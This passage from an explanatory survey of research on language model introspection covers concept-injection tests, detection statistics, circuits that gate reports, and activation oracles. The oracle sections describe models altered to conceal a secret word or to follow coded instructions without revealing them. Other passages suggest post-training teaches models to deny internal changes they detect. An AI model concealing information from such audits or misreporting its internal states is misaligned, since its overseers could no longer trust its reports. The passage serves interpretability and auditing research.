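| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was a real injection, the model usually detected something but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt. More surprisingly, it missed more than half of the manipulated prompts, even though they were in plain English. When it did report interference, it chose "injection" in 52% of the trials with an injection and 38% of those with a manipulated prompt, which is a weak sign that it could distinguish the two. But the results varied greatly between concepts, and with the other wording the model did about as well as chance. No model passed the three-way test.

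These failures show that success in Lindsey's test doesn't establish that a model can recognize an injection as an injection. As Singh and colleagues say, they do not show that the models cannot introspect. A model might monitor its states without knowing where they came from, just as someone with a tune in their head knows what they are thinking about even if they cannot remember whether they heard it on the radio. Passing the test also would not meet the researchers' own second-order condition, because a model could learn to recognize some sign of an injection without representing its own state.

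The choice of layer may also have made the test harder. The researchers tested each model at the settings where it identified injections most accurately, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. A change made so early passes through almost the whole network, much as a word in the prompt does. Lindsey's best results came from injections at much deeper layers, which might be easier to tell apart from text.

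The researchers could not run the test on Claude, since only Anthropic can alter its activations. Lindsey's experiment with the sentence and the injected word is the closest equivalent, but Claude never had to say which of two concepts came from the text and which from an injection, so we don't know whether Opus 4.1 would pass.

The three groups disagree less about the mechanism than their papers' titles suggest. Lindsey proposes that the model might detect activations that are unusual for the context. Lederman and Mahowald add that this signal carries little information about the concept, and Singh and colleagues add that it carries little about the source. Lederman and Mahowald still count such detection as introspection, but Singh and colleagues do not. Studies of the circuits behind detection give more direct evidence about the mechanism than further counts of right and wrong answers.

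### What a single "yes" is worth

Anyone who wants to use such reports needs to know both the hit rate, which is how often the model says "yes" when there is an injection, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it says "yes" when there isn't one. Singh and colleagues found a hit rate of 35.8% and a false-alarm rate of 19.6% for the small Llama 3.1 8B in the two-option test.

If a researcher ran this model 1,000 times and injected a concept in half of the runs, the 500 injected runs would produce 179 "yes" answers and the 500 clean runs would produce 98. Of these 277 "yes" answers, 179 would be correct, so a "yes" would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to 65%. Any other answer would lower it only to 44%, because the model misses most injections.

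The general formula is:

chance of an injection after "yes" = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, or how common injections are, would presumably be low outside an experiment. If one run in 100 contained an injection, 10,000 runs would produce about 36 correct "yes" answers and 1,940 false ones, so a "yes" would be right less than 2% of the time.

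Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report a hit rate of 39.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% for their most successful prompt. The hit rate is only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, but a "yes" is much stronger evidence that a concept was planted.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "Yes" is right if half of runs have an injection | "Yes" is right if 1 run in 100 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Singh and colleagues | 35.8% | 19.6% | 65% | 2% |
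| Best prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 34% |

The small number of control trials matters because Lindsey's 100 clean trials are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, with a hit rate of 20% and injections in one run out of 100, about 15 of every 16 "yes" answers would be wrong.

Researchers often combine the two rates in a single measure, the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple interpretation. Take one run with an injection and one without, at random. The AUROC is the probability that the run with the injection gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that they always separate the two. For yes-or-no answers, it reduces to:

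AUROC = 0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

This gives 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.70 for the best prompt in *Latent Introspection*. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how reliable a "yes" is. A model with a 20% hit rate and no false alarms scores only 0.60, even though every "yes" it gives would be correct.

### Changes that models do not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and scored them by AUROC. Each model received an ordinary question from a standard test of knowledge, mathematics or coding. Ferrara altered part of the model's computation, for example by adding noise to its activations, scaling them or setting them to zero, and asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched runs, Ferrara asked the same thing but altered nothing.

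None of the models did better than chance. The main estimate, an AUROC of 0.5007, comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two models with about 7 billion weights each, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. With that much data, Ferrara could use a statistical test of equivalence to put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

The two untrained models in Ferrara's test did not report his changes to their activations, even though the changes were detectable. A probe could tell from the activations, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, whether he had intervened. The test was also sensitive enough to register accurate reports, since a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he had trained to report such changes scored nearly 1.0 on it.

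Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings gave some information about whether Ferrara had altered its computation, even though its yes-or-no answers gave none. The model gave the same answer in every run that he could score, so every pair of altered and unaltered runs was a tie and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. When he asked how sure it was, however, it was less confident in the altered runs. An observer who always picked the less confident run in a pair as the altered one would be right about 65% of the time, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.647 that Ferrara reports.

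Lower confidence does not necessarily mean that the model was monitoring itself. Damage to a computation may make every answer less certain, including the answer about whether there was damage, much as a tired person hesitates more without noticing that they are tired. The result still suggests that researchers should record a model's confidence as well as its answers.

Ferrara's result does not contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara tested models far smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 is likely to be, and most of the alterations didn't represent a concept. Lindsey found that even Opus 4.1 has more trouble noticing meaningless changes. The random vectors he injected had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model noticed any, and it then noticed only 9 out of 100. Detecting "bread" may depend on bread being a concept the model often uses, which would make concept injection a poor guide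 to whether models notice noise or faults in their own computations.

### Does detection grow with model size?

The open models vary widely in size, and their results show no steady trend with size. The table gives the share of "yes" answers in the two-option tests.

| Model | Weights | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 35.8% | 19.6% | Singh and colleagues |
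| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 10.9% | 0% | Singh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0% | 0% | Singh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials | Lederman and Mahowald |

The two Llama models allow the closest comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger one has about 50 times as many weights, but it did not say "yes" to more injections. It did make fewer false alarms, with none in 50 trials, compared with a rate of almost 20% for the smaller model. Llama 3.1 70B also made very few false alarms. Larger Llama models may therefore make fewer false alarms without being better at detecting injections. This is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts and injection strengths and treated incoherent answers differently.

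Among the Qwen models, generation seems to matter more than size. Qwen2.5-72B never reported a real injection in the two-option test, while the newer, smaller Qwen3-32B passed with one of the two wordings. Singh and colleagues also point out that if the test measures introspection, Llama 3.1 70B is substantially better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. They take this as a reason to doubt the test, but the gap may equally reflect the difference in scoring.

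Lindsey's results for Claude broadly agree with the Qwen results. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models, the more capable ones did not do consistently better. Models trained only through the first stage, in which they learn to predict text, raised many false alarms, and none had more successes than false alarms. Later training therefore seems to be essential, though he could not separate its effects from those of the earlier training. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover that model or later ones.

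The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a model no background information, injections barely changed its answers. The model reached the 39.9% hit rate only when they added a document explaining how a model could access earlier states. When they added a poetic document instead, injections made the model less likely to say "yes". A model may therefore score low only because nobody has found the right prompt.

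Some models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B wrongly denied an injection. They estimated what each model would have answered if it had stopped at a middle layer. The odds of "yes" over "no" at that layer were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". They cite earlier work by Theia Vogel, which found raised probabilities of "yes" in smaller models that never reported an injection. If this is common, a larger model could score higher because it is more likely to report injections that smaller models also detect.

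A fair test of scale would compare models of several sizes from one family, with the same post-training, the same prompts and enough control trials to measure rare false alarms. None of these studies ran such a test. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that some large models can report some injections with few false alarms, and that size alone does not predict which models will.

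## What inside the model produces the report

A model that correctly reports an injected concept must have some mechanism that turns changed activations into words. Singh and colleagues argue that this mechanism could be too simple to count as introspection. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. If injections reliably make the vector larger, the rule's reports will be accurate. They will also be grounded, because they change when the vector changes, and nobody could make equally accurate reports from the prompt alone. Yet the rule only links the vector's size to a sentence, and nothing in it represents the vector as a state of the model.

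Every computation in a language model depends on its activations, so this dependence alone can't distinguish introspection from other computations. A model that labels a film review as favourable also gets the label from its activations, but this wouldn't ordinarily count as introspecting on its representation of the review. Singh and colleagues compare the further requirement to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For example, a reflective program that averages a list of prices could first look up what type of data the list holds, and stop if it contains text. The second-order condition requires a model to have descriptions of its own activations in a similar sense.

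Those who define introspection by what it does can reply that reliable causal dependence is enough. On Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, a model with the threshold rule would introspect, and such a model may be all an engineer needs to find out whether someone has tampered with it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They require only that the internal change affect the report through an internal route, without being translated directly into an answer.

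The second-order condition is also hard to apply. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The condition fits only some theories of self-knowledge. If people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, they may not meet the condition either.

Singh and colleagues support this with research on animals. When psychologists reported that animals monitor their own uncertainty, critics explained the same behaviour without any monitoring, and researchers eventually needed evidence from the brain as well to make progress. The distinction also matters in practice, because a threshold rule will miss any change that doesn't alter the vector's size, whereas a model that represents its own processing as abnormal should detect several kinds of change. High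 accuracy on one test doesn't show which mechanism a model uses, but the circuit that produces its answers might.

### From an injected vector to a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced such a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and studied how the model came to answer "yes" or "no".

They first tested whether the model detects some concepts more often simply because their vectors point in a direction that favours "yes". They divided the concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and found the direction between the two groups' average vectors. If this direction explained everything, giving an often-detected concept the value of a rarely detected one along it would remove the difference between the groups, and swapping the rest of the vector would have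 no effect. The first swap reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0% and the second reduced it to 44.4%, so both the direction and the rest of the vector affect detection.

The researchers then tested which layers contribute to detection. When they replaced the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average output from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into a clean one. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

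To look inside the MLPs, they used a set of features that imitates them, much like the replacement network behind the trace of 36+59. Two types of feature stood out:

- Gate features promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows stronger. Many of them also respond to ordinary text just before or within a negative answer.
- Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in one particular direction, and each slightly suppresses the gates. Some belong to a topic, such as the geological features that respond to "granite", while others respond to things like interjections.

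A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these features could work together. Suppose "yes" would lead "no" by 1 unit without the gate, and the gate adds 3 units to "no". The model then says "no" by a margin of 2. If an injection activates 12 evidence carriers and each reduces the gate by 0.2, the gate falls to 0.6 and "yes" wins by 0.4. If an injection activates only 4, the gate falls to 2.2 and the model still says "no". In Gemma, too, the main gate remained more active for concepts the model rarely detected.

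The evidence for the gates is causal. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during injected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates in clean runs to the activity seen during an injection, the model reported injections that had not happened up to 25.1% of the time. The evidence for individual carriers is weaker, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. But removing all the carriers identified for the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

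Detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on partly different parts of the network. Detection worked best when the researchers injected concepts in the middle layers. To study naming separately, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. Naming then improved as the injection moved towards the last layers, where a vector for "bread" can push the model directly towards the word. Returning the gates to normal cut detection by about three-quarters, but reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities. *Latent Introspection* complicates that separation, because the prompts that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detect injections also tended to help it pick the concept from a list of nine. Two larger models showed no significant link between the two abilities.

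The circuit is more complicated than a single threshold, but it fits a first-order explanation. The carriers the researchers describe are features for geology, astronomy or informal speech, and the gates make the answer "no" more likely. None of them clearly represents a change in the model's own processing.

### What post-training adds

Before post-training, Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of clean runs and in about 40% of injected ones, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, to find out which stage changes this. After fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo still had more false alarms than hits. False alarms nearly disappeared after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour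 the better one.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version on 5,000 such pairs themselves. Its hit rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The hit rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate when they trained it only on the better answer from each pair, and 21.8 points below when they reversed the preferences. The contrast between better and worse answers therefore seems to matter. Pairs from any one domain produced some of the effect, so the subject of the answers matters less. The researchers do not know why this kind of training helps.

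Post-training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues reduced this learned reluctance, Gemma's detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They call the increase in false alarms modest, but it would matter outside the laboratory. If one run in 100 contained an injection, a "yes" from the modified model would be right only about 8% of the time.

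The researchers got a larger effect by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations in every run. They trained it on correct answers about 400 concepts, and on 100 others it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. The vector also helped with injections in layers after the one where it acted, and the researchers conclude that it mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. However, with the vector in place, the main gate mattered less and features in later layers mattered more, so the model may also have learned a partly new route to the answer.

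### Separate heads for "whether" and "where"

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that run in parallel. They listed ten words, injected a concept into one of them or into none, and told the model to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the injection from anything it had already written.

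Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave the right label in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected runs, where guessing among the labels would give 10%. They correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of clean runs. In each model's middle layers, the researchers found 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of all its heads, that affect whether the model reports a position. These heads are separate from the gate features in Gemma's MLPs. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help determine which position the model reports.

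To test this division, Zou and colleagues combined outputs from different runs, for example the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at the third word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at the seventh. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' run 3% to 5% of the time. When the gate heads' outputs came from a clean run, supplying the location through the router heads did not fully restore the reports.

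The researchers see this as indirect support for Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, because the model can hold information about the location without expressing it. The result is evidence against a direct route from the injection to the label. But a fire alarm could have one circuit that decides whether to sound and another that displays the room, and that wouldn't mean the alarm represents its own state.

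Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced hardly any correct answers, and no more reports than clean runs. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But the comparison is uneven, because they chose the 300 concepts the models located best from a large vocabulary and did not select the random vectors. Their comparison between concepts is more informative. Concepts the models located well changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more than concepts they located poorly, but the changes were a much better match for what the heads respond to. The evidence carriers also have preferred directions, so both studies count against the literal threshold rule, in which only the size of a change matters.

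Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that was important for detection. This may be compatible with the result from Zou and colleagues, since reporting a location requires the model to carry information from one word to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues also searched for groups of heads that work together, which testing one head at a time could miss.

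### A trace that needs no monitoring

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to locate an injection. They altered the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

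| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, so early in training the information was present where the model produces its answer but did not affect the answer. However, a model at that stage probably can't answer any kind of question well, and the probe learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is therefore weaker evidence about introspection than its size suggests.

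The result before training is more revealing, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about itself. Rubin and colleagues found similar traces in three other random networks whose prompts did not mention alterations or ask a question. Even after 256 further tokens, a probe could identify the altered sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when nothing had changed. Attention passes any disturbance on to later tokens, and blocking attention to the altered sentence stopped the disturbance from reaching those tokens. A model that locates an injection may therefore only need to learn to read a trace that its architecture leaves even without training.

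The released base model located injections without any post-training, which seems to conflict with Gemma's results, but the two tasks differed. Rubin and colleagues altered a sentence in every prompt and made the model choose one, so it never had to recognize when a prompt had not been altered. Gemma could not do that before post-training. Pretraining may teach a model to use the trace, and post-training may add the default "no" that makes a "yes" informative. Consistent with this, Gemma's main gate responded much more weakly before post-training.

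### A "yes" that the last layers suppress

A signal inside a model can also change the probabilities of its possible answers without changing the answer it gives. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), Theia Vogel injected the concept "cat" while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange, then removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The model said no, but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, a change that someone reading only the answers would almost certainly have missed.

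As in *Latent Introspection*, the effect became much larger when the prompt explained how a model could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" then rose from 0.757% to 53.1% for "cat" and to 20.2% for "bread". With filler text of the same length, it reached only 4.2% for "cat". The injections barely affected the answers to unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

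To find where the signal is lost, Vogel used the logit lens, which estimates the model's answer at each layer by applying the final output step to that layer. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of 64. The "yes" appeared at about layer 46, and the last two layers strongly suppressed it. *Latent Introspection*, a fuller study by Vogel and others that used nine concepts, found the same pattern. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 before falling sharply.

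Vogel suggests that post-training may have taught the model to deny injections it has detected. Gemma's results with reduced reluctance fit this idea, but neither Qwen study tests it. The later part of the signal also appeared, more weakly, in runs without an injection, so the last layers may be removing false alarms along with correct reports. Injections also shifted the model's answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be an increase in the model's uncertainty.

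The studies place the loss at different points:

| Study | Where the information is present | Where it fails to reach the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Evidence carriers, mostly just after the injection at layer 37 | Gates from layer 45 onwards, if they stay active |
| Zou and colleagues, three smaller models | The end of the prompt, from about halfway to two-thirds of the way through the network | Gate heads in the layers just before that |
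| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | The last token of the prompt, at layer 24 of 64 | Somewhere after layer 24, early in training |
| Vogel and *Latent Introspection*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 46 to 62 of 64 | The last two or three layers |

These findings differ but don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models, tasks and ways of measuring information. The experiments on gates and gate heads provide stronger evidence than the probes, because changing these components changed the answer.

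### What would show a second-order representation

None of these studies demonstrates a second-order representation, and *Latent Introspection* explicitly makes no such claim. Singh and colleagues describe the work on Gemma's circuit as a first step towards the evidence they want. They list three signs that a feature represents the model's own processing: it responds to different kinds of abnormality, researchers can separate what it represents from the cue that activates it, and the model uses it for something, such as expressing doubt.

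These studies do not test the last sign. They all measure answers to a question about the injection, so they cannot show whether the model uses what it detects for anything else. Singh and colleagues draw on a comparison with the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

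A more convincing experiment would disturb a model while it worked on an ordinary task, such as a long sum. Researchers would look for a feature that activates whenever they inject a concept, add noise or damage a layer, but not when a strange prompt makes the activations equally unusual. Turning this feature up in an undisturbed run should make the model report a disturbance and also check its sum or express less confidence. Turning it down in a disturbed run should stop these behaviours but leave the errors in the sum. If a circuit only connects an injection to the word "yes", adjusting it would change only the report.

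## Training models to explain their own computations

Tracing a circuit like Gemma's takes specialists, custom tools and a lot of time. As an alternative, Belinda Li proposes training the model itself to answer questions about how it works, which she calls introspective interpretability. She cites ChatGPT as a precedent, since its underlying technology was several years old when it reached the public through a simple chat window. She thinks interpretability research needs an equally simple interface.

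Suppose a doctor consults a model and it diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The doctor could ask in the same conversation what led to the diagnosis. If the model had followed the doctor's hunch against the clinical evidence, Li wants its explanation to include that fact.

Li expects models to need less training data because they have direct access to their own computations. She also hopes that skills will combine, much as they do in ordinary language training. A model that can explain what a feature represents and identify which parts of a computation affect an answer might then handle a question that requires both skills.

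### Questions with answers that researchers can check

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested the claim about data. They fine-tuned "explainer" models on three kinds of question, each with a known way of finding the right answer:

- Feature descriptions state what kind of text activates a feature. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models describe features from examples of text that activate them.
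- Activation patching replaces part of one computation with the same part of another. The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and copy in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.
- Input ablation removes part of the prompt. The model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the model would answer without the hint.

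For the last two, the researchers get the correct answer by running the experiment. In all three, they train a copy of the model to describe the original, which they call the target and leave unchanged, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

A feature is a vector, so the researchers insert it into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go. The question is something like "What does this mean at layer 12?", with the vector in place of "this". After training, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on features it had not seen. Another language model graded its descriptions against the catalogue. The untrained model scored 40.1, even when only the best of its five attempts at each feature counted. Reusing the catalogue's description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned to do more than look up the closest match.

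Mistakes in the catalogue make these scores a less reliable measure of the explainer. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored zero, they attributed only about 27 of the scores to errors by the explainer. Poor catalogue entries were a more common cause. For example, the catalogue entry for a feature that responds to phrases like "rather than" is about technical computing terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

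In the other two tasks, models explained themselves better than they explained each other. The table shows how often an explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Other trained model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
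| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of the hint questions, but removing it changed the answer in about two-thirds of them. Being able to answer the questions therefore did not make the model able to explain a hint's effect.

The training also needed fairly little data. With about 32,000 features (1,024 per layer), or 0.8% of those available, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on the measures of feature description. With the same amount of data, Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores when describing Llama's features, and those final scores were lower than Llama's.

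### Is the advantage only a shared number format?

Two models can represent the same concept with quite different numbers. As a greatly simplified example, suppose "city" is mostly the third number in Llama's vectors and the seventh in Qwen's. A copy of Llama can use a Llama vector immediately, while Qwen has to learn a translation from the training examples. Llama's advantage would then come from encoding concepts in the same way as the model it explains, and would not require any special knowledge of itself.

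Li and colleagues compared several explainers for Llama 3.1 8B, including closely related models, and their own results support this explanation for feature descriptions. The score for whole activations measures how well a description predicts where in a text the model's activations will resemble the vector.

| Explainer | Score on new features | Score on whole activations | Similarity to the target's activations |
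|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation learned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without one | 63.9 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |

Llama 3 8B, a different model with the same design and very similar training, did as well as the target itself. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, the researchers first trained a small translation layer to match the two models' activations, using ordinary text and no explanations. This step alone raised the larger model's score by 10 points on features and nearly tripled it on whole activations. When they used Google's Gemma 2 9B as the target, its chat-trained version scored 57.1 and a copy of the target scored 43.5.

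If the best outsider is a sibling, a model therefore describes its own features only as well as the sibling does, or worse. Li and colleagues still call this pattern privileged access and say that a model's features are best explained "by itself and its variants". Their definition compares a model with any other model that has equal resources, which would include a sibling. On that reading, the feature results do not meet the definition.

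But a shared format cannot explain the hint results, because the explainer receives only text in that task, and it can explain at most part of the activation patching results. Qwen3-8B trained without the copied activation still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes, more than Llama did with the activation.

Self-simulation could account for much of what is left. A model can predict its answer without the hint by working out its answer to the question alone. A nearly identical model might be able to do this too. Li and colleagues compared only Llama and Qwen on these two tasks, so they lack the comparison between nearly identical models that made the grammar study informative.

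Li would probably accept much of the criticism, since she gives the shared format as one reason to expect self-explanation to need less data. An engineer who wants explanations without much training data can still use a copy of the model. The criticism matters more to anyone who takes the result as evidence of self-knowledge.

### Reading stored activations

If a shared format provides most of the benefit, the explainer doesn't have to be the model whose computation it explains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations recorded from another run, in *Activation Oracles*. A user gives a prompt to the model being studied and saves its activations from one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt containing a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" Just after the oracle's second layer, the software rescales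 each saved vector and adds it to the activations at one placeholder. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

Each oracle is a copy of a chat model with an adapter. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three types. In some, it answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it classified a text, for example by whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, it predicted the words just before or after the passage the activations came from. These examples can be made from any text without labeling. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

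The hardest tests used models altered to conceal information. One set of models gave players hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, where a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any of these altered models.

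An oracle might succeed on some tasks by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then answering from that text. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and took activations from a prompt that gave only a name. The oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and the oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. Without the training, the open models recovered about 5%. The oracles could therefore read some information about the person from the activations, although they usually failed to recover a given fact.

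An activation oracle is more like a measuring instrument than a model that introspects. A person chooses the layer, the tokens and the question, and the model being studied plays no part in answering. The oracle describes a vector from an earlier run rather than its own current state. Even when the oracle and the model started from the same weights, the arrangement resembles Kammerer and Frankish's example of a neuroscientist with her brain scans.

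### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess and do not show when they are unsure. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of assigning a confidence level to an oracle's answer. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 trials for each method. Confidence levels are well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

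The simplest method is to ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100. This method failed on every oracle. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of trials, so its average confidence was about 78 percentage points too high.

Two other methods worked much better. One is to ask the oracle the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. The other is to give the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The table shows each method's AUROC, which measures how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

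| Oracle | Accuracy in free text | Accuracy with a list | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement of 20 answers | AUROC, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The list improves accuracy because most wrong free-text answers are generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list excludes. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, the list method found it about a quarter of the time, so the oracle had extracted information from the activations that was missing from its free-text answers. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates and must rely on the less accurate free-text answers.

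Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to choose a label from "very low" to "very high", then measured the probability of each label directly. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its exact probability gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81. As in Ferrara's study, the finer measure revealed more than the answer itself. Although the oracles were trained to verbalize activations, the numbers they wrote did not reflect the uncertainty present in their own activations.

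### When the answer is in the text

Through causal bypassing, an explainer can also be accurate without using the activations it should be describing. Suppose researchers train a model to report the value of one neuron on a scale from 0 to 10, and the neuron happens to respond to cities. The model could learn to read the neuron, or it could learn to say "8" whenever the text mentions a city. In this invented example, only the last two rows distinguish them:

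| Text | Neuron's value | Report from reading the neuron | Report from reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She moved to Tokyo" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "She peeled an onion" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "She moved to Tokyo", neuron set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| "She peeled an onion", neuron set to 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Testing the model on thousands of new sentences would not help if they were all like the first two rows. Li gives a similar example from her own field. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" to the model's answer in "Paris is the capital of", so training on such sentences may reward common sense. She regards finding examples whose answers can't be guessed from the text as an unsolved problem, which researchers may have to work on during training.

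*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* proposes adding cases like the last two rows to the training data. The method changes an internal value while the model processes a text, and trains the model to report the changed value. A rule based on the text alone then gives wrong answers, so training discourages it. Reports of both natural and altered values became more accurate than with training on ordinary examples, especially on data unlike the training data.

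This is good evidence that the choice of training examples affects whether a report is grounded. The researchers used simple quantities, such as the activity of a single neuron, because they can set these precisely. Li most wants explanations such as "the doctor's suggestion influenced the diagnosis", but nobody can yet set that kind of influence precisely.

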